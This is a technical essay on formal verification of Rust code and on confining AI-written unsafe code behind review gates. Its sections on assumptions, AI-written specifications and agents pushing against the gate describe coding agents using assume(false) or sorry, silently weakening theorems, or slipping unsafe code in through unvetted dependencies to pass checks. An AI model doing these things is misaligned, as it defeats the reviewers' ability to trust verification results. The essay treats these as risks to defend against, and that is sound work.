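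## What does a full proof remove from human review, and what does it add?

Kani has to determine automatically whether a function can fail, and it couldn't do so for much of the standard library. In deductive verification, somebody writes a specification, which states precisely what the code must do. A person or an AI system then writes a proof that the code meets the specification in every possible run, and the computer only has to check that each step of the proof follows from the rules of logic.

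Reviewers don't have to read the proof, because the checker verifies it. If the specification covers everything that matters, they don't have to read the code either. They still have to judge the specification and trust both the checker and whatever connects the proof to the program that runs.

### A verified sort that loses the data

Verus is a tool for proving things about Rust programs. The programmer writes the specification next to the code, and Verus translates both into formulas for an automatic solver. If the solver gets stuck, the programmer adds intermediate steps, such as a fact that holds on every round of a loop. Here is an attempt to specify sorting:

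```rust
fn sort(list: Vec<u64>) -> (result: Vec<u64>)
    ensures
        forall|i: int, j: int|
            0 <= i < j < result@.len() ==> result@[i] <= result@[j],
{
    Vec::new()
}
```

`result@` is the returned list, treated as a mathematical sequence. The condition after `ensures` requires that no item is larger than a later one. Verus should accept this function even though it throws the data away and returns an empty list, because an empty list has no two items in the wrong order.

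The obvious repairs don't all work:

1. Suppose the specification also requires the result to be as long as the input. A function may then return 0, 0, 0 when given 3, 1, 2.
2. Suppose it also requires the same values to appear in both lists. A function may still return 1, 2, 2 when given 1, 1, 2, which loses one item and duplicates another.
3. What works is to require a permutation, meaning that each value appears equally often in both lists. In Verus this is `result@.to_multiset() == list@.to_multiset()`.

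One ordinary test would expose the function that returns an empty list. A gap in a less familiar specification, such as a missing rule that a refund can't exceed the payment, could go unnoticed for much longer. A reviewer can look for such gaps by inventing wrong results and checking that the specification rules them out.

### Proving unsafe code with separation logic

Specifications about memory need extra notation because two pointers can hold the same address. Rust's `LinkedList` stores each item in its own node, along with the addresses of the nodes before and after it. If two lists shared a node, freeing one list would corrupt the other. In ordinary logic, the programmer would have to state that the nodes in every pair are different.

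Separation logic builds this into the word "and". *Foundational VeriFast* (2026) illustrates it with a simple linked list for VeriFast, the tool that contributors used on Rust's `LinkedList`. With the type conversions left out, the definition is:

```
pred llist(head) =
    if head == 0 { true }
    else { *head |-> ?next &*& llist(next) }
```

The arrow means that the code owns the memory at address `head` and that this memory holds the value `next`. The symbol `&*&` means "and, in separate memory". A list is therefore either empty or a node followed by another list in separate memory. A list that looped back to its first node couldn't satisfy the definition, because that node would have to be separate from itself.

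Separation also lets a proof ignore most of the program. Write {P} C {Q} if code C, started when P holds, causes no undefined behaviour and leaves Q true when it finishes. With ∗ for "and, in separate memory", the frame rule is:

if {P} C {Q}, then {P ∗ R} C {Q ∗ R}

If C needs only the memory described by P, it can't affect any separate memory R. The proof of a function can therefore describe only the few nodes that the function touches.

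Cook and colleagues show the contract for `push_front_node`, the internal function that attaches a node to the front of a `LinkedList`. VeriFast checks it like this:

1. It assumes the contract's starting condition. The function owns a well-formed list of unknown length, the recorded length is right, and the new node is in separate memory.
2. It goes through the function line by line, using symbols in place of actual values. It keeps a record of the memory that the function owns and rejects any access outside it.
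3. At the end, the function must own a well-formed list with the new node at the front and a recorded length to match.

The proof treats the number of nodes as a symbolic value, so it covers lists of every length. A bounded check would have covered only lists up to a set maximum length. The proof also covers every item type at once, whereas Autoharness had to skip generic functions.

Contributors verified 19 functions directly. Another five, including `contains` and `remove`, have no unsafe code and call only verified functions, so they are also sound. The Rust Foundation stresses that the result holds for any caller that passes the type checker, including those no harness would have covered.

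VeriFast can't process the library's source code as it stands, so contributors had to rewrite some of it, for example by replacing `for` loops with a simpler kind. A second tool then checks that the rewritten code can do everything the original can. A third step confirms that the original still matches the official library. Without those checks, the proof might apply only to the rewritten version.

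The `LinkedList` proof assumes that the list uses the program's standard allocator. VeriFast checks that data behind a shared reference stays unchanged while in use, but not the aliasing restrictions on exclusive references or on `Box`, so a team would still want to run the list's tests in Miri. Cook and colleagues write at one point that VeriFast rules out all undefined behaviour in the functions it covers, including broken aliasing rules, but their account of the `LinkedList` proof is more cautious.

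Concurrent code is harder to verify. The campaign has published tasks for `Arc` and for atomic types, whose values several threads can change without a lock, but has not accepted a solution to either. VeriFast's test suite includes proofs of a simplified `Arc`, but these, like the RustBelt version, assume that all threads see changes in the same order.

### From Rust into Lean

Another approach is to translate Rust code into Lean, a language for writing programs and mathematical proofs about them. Runtime Verification's *From Rust Source Code to Mathematical Proof* describes how the company does this for cryptographic code. A tool called Charon simplifies the compiler's intermediate form of the program, and Aeneas turns the result into Lean functions. A similar tool, hax, handles some code that Aeneas can't.

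Lean functions take values and return values without changing anything in memory. Aeneas can translate a function like `push` because the borrow checker guarantees that nothing else can use the list during the call. Changing the list in place is then equivalent to taking the old list and returning a new one. Each translated function returns a result that records whether it succeeded, panicked or failed to finish.

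This removes pointers from the proof and makes it much simpler, but it only works for safe code. "We do not prove memory safety," the company writes. "Rust already did that." The proof therefore depends on the borrow checker being correct. If a program exploited the `grid` flaw and Aeneas accepted it, the Lean version would contain no freed memory, so a proof about that version wouldn't describe what the real program does.

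Aeneas also can't translate some generic functions or calls into outside crates. In those cases, Runtime Verification's engineers rewrite the mathematical core of the function as a small crate and verify that instead. They did this for `fold_matrix` in Plonky3, a cryptographic library. They consider the rewrite equivalent to the original but describe no mechanical check that it is, so a reviewer would have to compare the two.

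The company's own experience is with safe code, so it doesn't cover the unsafe code that partial review focuses on. For unsafe code, the company looks to newer tools such as cargo-anneal, which lets programmers write specifications and proofs for unsafe functions in their documentation comments.

| Route | Best suited to | What people trust besides the specification |
|---|---|---|
| VeriFast | Unsafe code | Its step-by-step execution and its account of what Rust code does |
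| Verus | Mostly safe code | Its translation into formulas, the solver, and Rust's borrow checker |
| Aeneas or hax, then Lean | Safe code | The translators, Rust's borrow checker, and Lean's proof checker |

All three also rely on the Rust compiler to turn the source code into the right machine instructions. *Foundational VeriFast* proposes to shorten the first row by making VeriFast produce a proof script after each successful run, so that people can rely on an independent proof checker.

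### Assumptions are a new kind of unsafe mark

No tool can prove everything, so each gives the programmer a way to tell it to accept something without proof. Here is one in Verus:

```rust
#[verifier::external_body]
fn third_fast(list: &Vec<u8>) -> (r: u8)
    ensures r == list@[2],
{
    unsafe { *list.get_unchecked(2) }
}
```

The first line makes Verus accept the contract without examining the body. The contract is missing a requirement that the list have at least three items, so Verus will approve a caller that passes only two, and the verified program will read past the end of the list.

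Like an unsafe block, `external_body` marks a claim that a person has to check. `assume(...)` has a similar effect inside a function. In Lean, `axiom` declares a fact without proof, and `sorry` stands in for a missing proof. A coding agent that can't finish a proof could use any of these to make the error go away.

Any statement follows from a contradiction, so an agent that writes `assume(false)` in a lemma can use that lemma to prove anything. A reviewer therefore has to find every assumption that a theorem depends on, including those in other files and in libraries.

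Unchecked assumptions are easier to find in Lean than in Rust. One Lean command lists every axiom a theorem relies on, including those in its dependencies, whereas Rust's `forbid(unsafe_code)` covers only a single crate. The list also shows any use of `sorry`, Lean's placeholder for a missing proof. When Anthropic had AI agents write a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, the finished proof used only Lean's three standard axioms. A program called a comparator also confirmed that the theorem matched the statement in Lean's main mathematical library, which ruled out the possibility that the agents had proved something easier.

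But some assumptions have to stay. A program that calls a C library or the operating system needs a contract for each call, and if nobody has verified the code being called, people have to read the contract and judge whether it is true.

### Kleppmann's case for not reading the code

In *Prediction* (December 2025), the computer scientist Martin Kleppmann argued that AI would bring formal verification into ordinary software development. He said it was rare because it was expensive. The seL4 operating system kernel had 8,700 lines of C in 2009, and proving it correct took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof, or about 23 lines of proof per line of code. For most software, a proof would cost the developer more than the bugs do, especially since users bear much of the cost of bugs.

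His argument then runs roughly as follows:

1. AI models are getting good at writing proofs. It doesn't matter if they make things up, because the checker rejects an invalid proof and the model has to try again.
2. AI also writes a lot of code that people would otherwise have to review.
3. If the AI can prove that its code meets a specification, people can ignore the code, just as they already ignore the machine code that a compiler produces.

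Kleppmann concedes that the difficulty then moves to the specification, but expects writing one to be much quicker than writing a proof by hand.

The prediction about how much work proofs take has held up well. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) describes how an AI agent wrote a 7,800-line proof about part of a compiler in about four days. A comparable proof had taken the post's author several months, and the agent started from that earlier proof. The author wrote none of the new proof, but chose the agent's next target and explained the reasoning when it got stuck. Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025) describes another tool that uses AI to add the hints an automatic solver needs, since few developers know the necessary logic.

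Programmers can ignore machine code because they have read the source code, which defines what the program should do. If they stop reading source code too, the specification has to define that instead, and somebody has to read it as carefully as they would have read the program.

### No-crash proofs for 123 libraries

The largest test of the idea so far appeared in October 2026. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude, working with the verification company Theorem's tools and staff, proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. All 123 are in OSS-Fuzz, Google's project for fuzzing open-source software. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs cover 239 fuzz-test entry points, the small programs that pass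 a fuzzer's input to a library. For each one, the theorem is roughly this:

> For every input smaller than 64 MB, the compiled program, run on a modelled RISC-V processor under a modelled Linux, exits normally, with no crash, memory safety error or failed assertion.

The researchers converted the fuzz tests into 239 specifications automatically, so nobody had to write them by hand. They also found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library for reading XML files, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report.

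The restrictions matter, though:

- **Platform.** Most servers and phones use x86 or ARM processors, not RISC-V. If a library's source code contains undefined behaviour, a compiler may turn it into something harmless for one processor and harmful for another.
- **Coverage.** A library function that the fuzz test never calls is outside the theorem.
- **Environment.** OpenNET lists threads, dynamic linking (loading libraries when a program starts or while it runs) and faulty hardware among the things the proofs leave out.
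- **Correctness.** A library that rejected every file as invalid could satisfy the theorem.

A Rust program that calls one of these libraries also needs a correct binding. A proof that libssh2 cannot crash, for example, would not have revealed the ssh2 bug, which was in the Rust code.

OpenNET describes two cases in which Anthropic proved more than the absence of crashes. Claude proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a widely used compression library, follows the published standard for its data format. It also wrote a Rust interpreter for part of the Python language and used Verus to prove that the interpreter matches a formal description of how Python behaves. The proof can't show that this description is right, so the researchers ran 1.7 million random programs in both the new interpreter and the usual one. The results agreed for 99.95% of the programs, and the other 850 or so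 all reportedly involved known edge cases.

### Removing the compiler from the trusted base

These proofs are about compiled code, so they don't rely on a compiler and remain valid even if Rust's borrow checker or code generator has a bug. Such a bug can undermine a proof about Rust source code.

Two other groups have done similar work on more common processors. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes a proof covering a complete Linux program on x86. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo et al., 2026) reports proofs of security properties for the compiled 64-bit ARM version of libsignal, the main implementation of the protocol behind the Signal messaging app. One of those properties is a far more useful guarantee than not crashing. It is forward secrecy, which means that someone who steals the current keys can't read earlier messages.

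A proof about compiled code requires people to trust a model of the processor instead of the compiler. Leip argues that this makes the trusted base much smaller, because nobody has to trust the compiler and a complete model of the processor is smaller than one of a programming language. The same model also works for programs written in many languages. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, agrees that the approach helps but considers the remaining base "still huge", because people have to trust the models of both the processor and Linux. Keles would also like people to name the properties that were proved instead of calling software "formally verified".

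### A buffer overflow beneath a verified program

In another project, ten AI agents wrote lean-zip, a version of zlib in Lean, and proved it correct. One of the main theorems states that for any data under 1 GB, compressing it and then decompressing it gives back the original. kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* recounts an attempt to break it. The author removed the theorems and documentation, so that Claude wouldn't give up on seeing that the code was verified, and had it attack the program with fuzzers. After about 105 million runs, Claude had found a buffer overflow:

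1. A 156-byte ZIP file gives the size of its contents as 2⁶⁴ − 1 bytes, the largest number that fits in 64 bits.
2. lean-zip passes this number to Lean's file-reading function without comparing it with the size of the file.
3. Lean's runtime, the C++ code that every compiled Lean program relies on, adds 24 bytes for its own records. The total is 2⁶⁴ + 23, which doesn't fit in 64 bits and wraps around to 23.
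4. The runtime reserves 23 bytes and then reads up to 2⁶⁴ − 1 bytes into them.

The theorem is still true. The overflow is in the runtime, which the proof assumes is correct, and it affected every version of Lean until then. The number reached the runtime through lean-zip's archive reader, about which nobody had proved anything. The same missing check also let a small file crash the program by making it request too much memory.

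Claude found no memory errors in lean-zip's own code. This is partly because Lean, like safe Rust, prevents most memory errors without any theorem about compression, so the result is weaker evidence for the value of the proofs than it might appear. It still suggests that attackers are more likely to find flaws in the software that verified code runs on, or in the unverified code around it, than in the verified code itself.

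Someone who read only the round-trip theorem could also easily overestimate what it proves. A "compressor" and "decompressor" that both returned their input unchanged would satisfy it, and it doesn't cover files made by other programs. lean-zip has further proofs about the compression format.

### When AI writes the specification

If people rarely read the specification, an AI system's mistakes in it matter more than its mistakes in the proof, which the checker catches. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) gives an example from the FaithformBench benchmark. Researchers gave an AI model the deliberately false step that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51 (the correct value is 9 × 5 = 45). The model translated it into Lean with *x* as a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so the translated statement can be proved even though the original step is false. An impossible assumption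 in a Kani harness has the same effect.

Tolmach and Klaus work at Runtime Verification, which sells human expertise in this field, but the studies they cite support their concern. In one, 89.5% of an AI agent's graduate-level mathematical statements compiled, but only 60.5% were faithful to the original. In another, AI-written Verus specifications left out conditions on the input, accepted wrong results and rejected right ones. AI judges missed a quarter of these failures.

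*Agentic Proving for Program Verification* (Sosso, Arora and Spitters, 2026) reports a more encouraging result. Claude wrote "arguably valid" specifications for 98.8% of the problems in Clever, a benchmark for writing verified programs in Lean. But each benchmark problem comes with a description of what the program should do, and real projects often have no complete description. The rate for ordinary software probably depends heavily on how well people have explained what they want.

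An agent may also change the specification halfway through. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* warns that models can silently weaken a theorem to make it easier to prove. Chaudhuri and colleagues guard against this by having one agent write specifications with human guidance, while separate agents then write the proofs on their own. The system accepts a proof only if Lean's checker confirms it against the approved specification. Other teams could do the same with little effort by putting specifications in files that the proving agent can't edit.

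### How much is left to read?

Proofs are getting longer than anyone could read. OpenNET puts the no-crash proofs at about 180 million lines, and Keles mentions a billion. Even the lower figure would take a person about 17 years at one line a second for eight hours a day. For review, what counts is the length of the specification and everything it relies on:

| Case | What people have to judge | What it covers |
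|---|---|---|
| Sorting | About three lines | Any sorting function, however complicated |
| lean-zip's round trip | One theorem of a few lines | The compressor and decompressor together |
| `push_front_node` | A 13-line contract and a shared definition of about 20 lines | One short function |
| libsignal | About 26,000 lines, including the model of the processor | Security properties of a messaging protocol |

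A specification can be a tiny fraction of the code if the task is easy to describe but hard to carry out, as with sorting or compression. For code that mostly moves pointers around, the specification can be as long as the function. These cases are too few to give a meaningful average. The libsignal figure looks large, but the agents' proofs are 250 times as long, and other projects can reuse the processor model.

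A full proof may reduce human review the least for ordinary business software. A payroll program, for example, is mostly special rules, and its specification would have to repeat nearly all of them. Keles adds that correctness gets harder to define the closer code is to its users, since no formula describes a good screen layout.

Memory safety is the easiest case. For the `bytes` module, a programmer would tell VeriFast that `ptr` points to `cap` bytes that the list owns. If this invariant were too weak, the proof for `push` would fail, and if it were too strong, the proof for `new` would fail. A reviewer doesn't have to judge the invariant, because the proof must ultimately show that no safe program can cause undefined behaviour through the module, and this condition is the same for every safe interface and comes with the tool. The 13-line contract of `push_front_node` is likewise only a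 step in the proof. For a crate with a safe interface, a complete proof could replace reading the whole module, leaving people to check only the assumptions and the tools. People still need to review the contracts of public unsafe functions, unless somebody also verifies all their callers.

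## How can AI-written code be kept out of the trusted core?

Most crates with unsafe code have no full proof, so people still have to read them. A team can stop that reading from growing by deciding in advance where AI agents may write. A shop's server might have this layout:

```
server/
    core/       people own this; it may contain unsafe code
    orders/     agents write this under forbid(unsafe_code)
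    reports/    agents write this under forbid(unsafe_code)
```

The `bytes` module would go in `core`, where an agent working in `orders` can't add a function like `make_room`. People have to approve every change to `core`, including changes to its safe code.

Agents kept out of the core can do only what its safe functions allow. They can't finish their work if the core offers too little, but each function added to it gives people more code to read. Every function also has to be sound, because nobody reviews the calls to it.

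### Operating systems with a small unsafe core

An operating system is a hard test of this layout because it controls hardware, which usually requires unsafe code. *safeL4* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2027) describes a system that confines unsafe code to a microkernel, the small part of an operating system that everything else depends on. The file system, drivers and scheduler are separate crates that must contain only safe code. All their dependencies must also be safe code, except the microkernel, its own dependencies, and the two parts of Rust's standard library that work without an operating system.

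The team's driver for an SD card shows how this works:

1. The original driver read the card's registers with `ptr::read_volatile`, an unsafe function that can read any address.
2. In safeL4, the microkernel creates an object that represents those registers and gives the driver a capability, a token that lets its holder use the object.
3. To read a register, the driver presents the token. The microkernel checks the token's rights and the register's position, then performs the unsafe read itself.

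The driver can't forge a token, because the token's fields are private to the microkernel's crate. Xu and colleagues also removed every unsafe block from an existing file system, RedoxFS, which had used unsafe code to treat bytes from the disk as Rust values. The microkernel now supplies a macro for this, which accepts only types that contain no pointers. The macro has to write an `unsafe impl` into the file system's crate, so the macro is part of the trusted base.

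The core's interface can be wrong. Theseus, another experimental system in Rust, gives a driver an exclusive reference to registers that the device can change at any time. This breaks Rust's aliasing rules, so a driver written entirely in safe code could still have undefined behaviour.

Xu and colleagues counted the lines that end up in each finished system:

| System | Trusted: Rust's libraries | Trusted: the system's own code and dependencies | Not trusted | Trusted share |
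|---|---|---|---|---|
| safeL4 | 6,248 | 2,720 | 6,081 | 60% |
| Asterinas | 9,442 | 11,090 | 58,165 | 26% |
| RedLeaf | 4,357 | 17,240 | 4,813 | 82% |
| Theseus | 8,720 | 40,459 | 9,595 | 84% |

Like safeL4, Asterinas confines unsafe code to a framework, and its operating system services are written in safe code. Its framework includes more than safeL4's, such as the physical memory manager. Its trusted share is lower than safeL4's only because it has nearly ten times as much safe code. For reviewers, the length of the trusted part matters more than its share, and Asterinas's is only 2.3 times as long as safeL4's. This suggests that an operating system can grow a lot without its trusted core growing in proportion, although these are two different designs.

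These counts leave out source code the build doesn't use. The full safeL4 source has 22,018 lines, of which 11,688 are in the microkernel and 1,765 are unsafe. Reviewers who follow the module rule may have to read most of the microkernel, or about half the system.

### What does the confinement cost?

safeL4 gains speed from its design. Most operating systems keep components apart with hardware, which lets each component access only its own memory, and switching between components takes time. In safeL4, a call to another component is an ordinary function call. It took 32 processor cycles, compared with 249 in seL4, and safeL4 was 1.9 times as fast on average across seL4's own tests. It was slower at some tasks, such as allocating a page of memory. A test with the SQLite database ran 23% faster than on Linux, but partly because safeL4's system calls do less. They don't check access rights,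 for example.

Confining unsafe code to the microkernel gives programmers less flexibility. They can't use a dependency that contains unsafe code, so even hash maps and locks have to come from the microkernel. The borrow checker can also force them to reorganise complex shared data.

A driver written entirely in safe Rust can still do damage by giving a device the wrong address, because some devices read and write memory without going through the processor. safeL4 therefore has to trust the drivers for these devices. Hardware called an IOMMU can limit which memory a device may use, and Asterinas relies on one, but safeL4 doesn't support it yet. The separation between safeL4's components also depends on Rust's type checker. A hostile component that exploited the `grid` flaw might escape, because no hardware barrier surrounds it.

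### Refusing trusted code from one package

In Rust, a crate's author decides whether to forbid unsafe code, and Cargo doesn't enforce the ban when it builds the crate as a dependency from the public registry. *Vx* (Kumar, 2026) describes a new language that lets the package's user decide instead. The user passes the compiler the flag `-no-trusted-code` with the package's name, and the build fails if a later version adds an unsafe block or a call to a C function.

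Another flag, `-audit`, lists everything in a program that the compiler accepts without checking. The list includes unsafe blocks, C functions, and assumptions, such as a statement that a pointer is valid. For one small example, it prints seven lines, each with a position in the source, then counts the trusted items in the parts of the standard library that the program uses. Those items include ten unsafe blocks.

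Vx's own trusted base is large:

| Part | Lines | Unsafe blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Compiler, in Rust | 152,249 | 18 |
| Compiler, in C++ | 18,869 | Not applicable |
| Support code for graphics chips and other devices, in C and related languages | 13,174 | Not applicable |
| Support code for running tasks, in Rust | 8,575 | 308, none with a safety comment |
| Standard library, in Vx | 34,437 | 434 |

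That is about 227,000 lines, not counting the LLVM compiler tools, the Z3 solver and 204 Rust crates that Vx also relies on. Even a program with an empty audit list depends on all of this code.

Vx is also an early research project, begun in May 2026, and Kumar lists eight ways its safe code is not yet safe. For example, a program can write past the end of an array because runtime bounds checks are off by default. A source file can also declare any C function safe. Kumar did this with `system`, which runs shell commands, and then called it without an unsafe block. `-audit` lists the declaration, and `-no-trusted-code` rejects it. Whatever happens to Vx, I think Rust's build tools should copy the package flag, because it catches updates that make a dependency stop being safe.

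### Hardware isolation when review fails

Expert review of a small core can fail too, as Bae's account of bugs in the standard library showed. A team can limit the damage by running its riskiest unsafe code as a separate process, with its own memory. Suppose the shop moves libssh2 out of its server and into a helper process, and the two processes exchange messages. An attacker who exploits a buffer overflow in libssh2 then controls the helper and can read everything that passes through it, but can't overwrite the server's memory. The team can restrict the attacker further by running the helper in a sandbox, where the operating system denies it access to files and other resources it doesn't need.

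This protection doesn't depend on Rust's compiler. safeL4 uses it for programs written in C, which run in hardware-isolated memory outside the safe components.

The overhead of isolation depends on how often the two sides communicate. A request and reply between isolated programs took 517 cycles under seL4. On the 1.4 GHz processor in that test, a million exchanges a second would use over a third of one core. A login over a network needs only a few exchanges, so isolating libssh2 would add little overhead. Isolating the `bytes` module would be impractical, because the program may call `push` for every byte it handles.

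### Google's rewrite of giflib

Google's *Scaling Memory Safety* describes an AI-assisted rewrite of giflib, a C library for reading GIF images. According to a Taiwanese news report by 何 (2026), *谷歌Gemini AI助C程式碼移植Rust 意外揪出零日漏洞*, two engineers had the Gemini model translate about 3,000 lines of C into Rust. They kept the original function names so that existing C programs could still call the library. People had to correct how the code handled pointer ownership, especially at the boundary between Rust and C.

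The engineers checked that the C and Rust versions produced identical images from more than 30 million real GIF files. They then ran a fuzzer for six days and 200 million rounds, which exposed two faults in the original C, including an out-of-bounds write that an earlier patch had introduced. Outside researchers later reported the same flaw publicly, but by then Google's servers were running the Rust version. The Rust version was about as fast as the C.

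何 doesn't say how much unsafe code remained. Some must have, because a Rust library called by C programs has to accept raw pointers from them. The human corrections were concentrated at that boundary, where partial review would direct them. InfoQ's *Google Rewrites Critical C Dependencies to Rust Using AI and Differential Fuzzing* (2026) also reports that AI translations need continuing human oversight.

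Google then removed its image-decoding sandboxes, which reduced the longest delays. This seems reasonable for the safe part of the new library. But a mistake in the unsafe boundary code could now affect the whole process, so that code needs more careful review than it did inside a sandbox.

### Crustify's bindings

An AI-written binding can't stay out of the trusted core, because it has to call C. Crustify's agents wrapped 42% of libgit2's public interface and 43% of ffmpeg's. The work took 52 hours for libgit2 and 59 for ffmpeg, and cost a little over $2,000 for each.

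People who use the bindings see almost no unsafe code. Only 1.6% of the public functions in the libgit2 binding are unsafe, and 0.4% in the ffmpeg binding. These figures exclude conversions to and from raw C values and some internal clean-up functions. Inside the bindings, though, unsafe blocks make up 16.6% of the code, not counting tests.

The agents wrote almost 4,800 tests. Some compile under `forbid(unsafe_code)` and check whether calls to the public functions can cause undefined behaviour. All the tests ran under sanitizers, but Miri could run fewer than a third of them because the rest call C. In the reviews, 10 of the 21 defects that caused undefined behaviour were reachable from safe code. One of them let a caller add an identifier of the wrong length to a Git repository, which made libgit2 write past the end of a buffer.

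One developer supervised both projects, approving the plans, checking the bindings after each group of modules, and sometimes correcting Crustify's prompts and tools, but didn't intervene in the agents' work. Momeu and colleagues never ran Crustify without the developer, so they don't know how much this supervision contributed. Reading all 2,097 unsafe blocks in the libgit2 binding at two minutes each would take 70 hours, longer than the agents needed to write the binding. A team that wants people to take responsibility for such a binding has to plan for that reading before the agents start.

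### How often do models reach for unsafe code?

Dasu, Santra and colleagues (2026), in *HEIMDALL*, provide the best measurements. Their tool, Heimdall, translates eBPF programs for the Linux kernel from C to Rust. The translations use Aya, a Rust library that offers typed functions in place of many of the kernel's raw ones. Heimdall works in steps:

1. An AI model writes the translation.
2. The Rust compiler checks it, with extra rules against unnecessary unsafe blocks, blocks without a safety comment, and blocks with several unsafe operations. The kernel's eBPF verifier then has to accept the compiled program.
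3. A scanner rejects code that bypasses Aya's safer functions.
4. Another tool works out everything the C and Rust versions can do, and a solver looks for an input on which they differ.
5. If there is one, the model decides whether the translation is wrong or the original C has a bug. Mistakes in the translation go back for repair, and a person looks at reported bugs in the C.

When the researchers asked coding agents to translate 51 programs without Heimdall, every translation compiled, but fewer than half passed the scanner:

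| Model | Passed the scanner: alone → with Heimdall | Passed every check: alone → with Heimdall | Unsafe operations per program: alone → with Heimdall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 41% → 98% | 10% → 96% | 18.0 → 17.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 35% → 98% | 12% → 98% | 19.7 → 19.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 45% → 86% | 6% → 69% | 6.3 → 9.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 37% → 88% | 4% → 78% | 26.4 → 26.7 |

The left-hand figures are for agents that had not been told the scanner's rules, some of which concern misuse of Aya rather than memory. The most common violation involved user-supplied settings, such as which process to watch. Aya has a typed function for reading them, but many translations read a global variable with unsafe code instead, so the user's choice could have no effect. Other translations turned a number into a function pointer to call the kernel directly. The models were also older than those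 Momeu and colleagues used later in the year.

The number of unsafe operations hardly changed, even though far more programs passed. Heimdall had replaced bad uses of unsafe code with acceptable ones, because Aya requires some unsafe code. GPT-5.4 had a low count because it wrapped a common unsafe call in one safe function and used that function everywhere. This can be good design, but a gate that counted unsafe operations would reward it even if the function were unsound.

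### Is the remaining unsafe code sound, and what does removing the rest cost?

Across its full set of 115 programs, Heimdall proved 109 translations equivalent to the original C, at an average cost of about $3. These translations contained an average of 15.5 unsafe operations. The proofs and the kernel's own check are strong evidence that those operations are harmless in these programs. But the proofs assume that every call to the kernel succeeds and that unwritten memory contains zeros. eBPF programs are also much smaller than most software.

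Better use of unsafe code didn't make these translations less correct. Far more of them matched the original with Heimdall, though its equivalence checks probably account for most of the improvement. The compiled programs were between 4% and 15% larger than the same agents' unrestricted translations. Speed was compared only with the original C: nine of ten translations took between 9% and 89% longer per run, and the tenth took less than half the time. Those figures measure the whole change from C to Rust, so they don't show how much avoiding unsafe code affects speed.

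Bun translated its code to Rust first and left removing unsafe code for later. Its developers were tired of fixing one memory error after another and wanted a language that would prevent them (Bun, 2026). *Bun's AI-Generated Rewrite from Zig to Rust* (dreamreal, 2026) reports that the agents wrote over a million lines of Rust and that the result passed 99.8% of the existing tests. Bun's own audit counted 13,365 unsafe blocks in it. Reading those at two minutes each would take one person 11 working weeks. The tests couldn't show that most of the blocks were unnecessary, because a program can behave correctly with or without unnecessary unsafe blocks.

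### A gate in the build

A written rule that agents must avoid unsafe code is easy to miss or ignore. A project can instead make new unsafe code fail the build unless a named person approves it:

1. The build server compiles every crate outside `core` with unsafe code forbidden. It passes this setting on the command line, so an agent can't remove it by editing the source.
2. It expands macros and checks the result in the same way where that is possible, because the ordinary setting misses unsafe code from other crates' macros.
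3. It rejects any new or updated dependency that has no audit record from a person the team trusts.
4. It blocks every change to `core` until one of the crate's owners has approved that exact version.

On GitHub, a file called `CODEOWNERS` can name the people:

```
/core/           @ana @tomas
Cargo.toml       @ana @tomas
Cargo.lock       @ana @tomas
/supply-chain/   @ana @tomas
/.github/        @ana @tomas
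```

`Cargo.toml` and `Cargo.lock` list a project's dependencies. Both need protection, because an agent can enable an optional feature of an existing dependency in `Cargo.toml` without changing `Cargo.lock`. The `supply-chain` directory, which holds cargo-vet's audit records, and `.github`, which holds the gate's settings, also need protection. Agents must use accounts that can't approve changes or bypass the rules.

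The file has no effect unless the project also requires the owners' approval. Vx's written rules forbid pushing changes directly to the main branch, but Kumar found that the repository didn't enforce the ban, and four commits went there directly in November 2026.

A project like Bun can't start by banning all unsafe blocks. It could list the existing ones and reject only new or changed ones, then shorten the list over time. The list should identify each block, because a limit on the total would let an agent replace a harmless block with a dangerous one.

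### What happens when agents push against the gate?

Suppose the team asks an agent to speed up `orders`. The agent can't write an unsafe block there, so it adds a dependency called `fastlist`:

```rust
// In the dependency `fastlist`
pub fn get(list: &[u8], i: usize) -> u8 {
    unsafe { *list.get_unchecked(i) }
}

// In `orders`, under forbid(unsafe_code)
fn third(list: &[u8]) -> u8 {
    fastlist::get(list, 2)
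}
```

The compiler accepts both crates, but the program reads past the end of any list with fewer than three items. Arvinte and Cornelius (2026) therefore write in *IDEAS for TRACTOR* that a Rust program's safety depends on all of its dependencies as well as its own code.

The gate would stop this change at `Cargo.toml`, but the approver may then have a harder job than before. A new unsafe block in `core` might take ten minutes to review, whereas a popular dependency can bring in dozens of other crates. If approving a dependency is easier than approving an unsafe block, the gate will move risk from a small, visible body of code to a large one that nobody reads. The owners should therefore ask whether a short function in `core` would do the same job.

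An agent might also ask the owners to add `get` to `core` as a safe function that skips the length check. The request looks small, and a busy owner might agree after checking only that `orders` calls it correctly. The next agent could then call `get` with a list of any length.

Agents may also pass the gate in ways that move an error instead of removing it. A program can store all its orders in one list and refer to each by its position, which needs no pointers or unsafe code. If it deletes an order and reuses the slot, a saved position for the old order now refers to another customer's order, so the customer sees the wrong data even though memory is safe.

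Heimdall's results suggest that agents usually comply when a safe alternative exists and the error message points them to it. Its scanner reports the broken rule and the offending code, and the share of Claude Opus 4.6's translations that passed the scanner rose from 35% to 98%. GPT-5.4 tended to give up early, which is preferable to a workaround. But the researchers wrote the scanner's rules by hand, and acknowledge that the rules don't cover problems they haven't yet seen.

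No one appears to have measured how often agents bypass such a gate by adding a dependency. Researchers could give agents tasks that they can complete slowly in safe code, quickly with an unsound crate, or quickly by asking for a change to the core, and count how often they choose each option. Until then, a team can estimate this roughly from its own records by counting the new dependencies added soon after the gate rejects an agent's unsafe code.

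## Can AI agents audit the trusted core?

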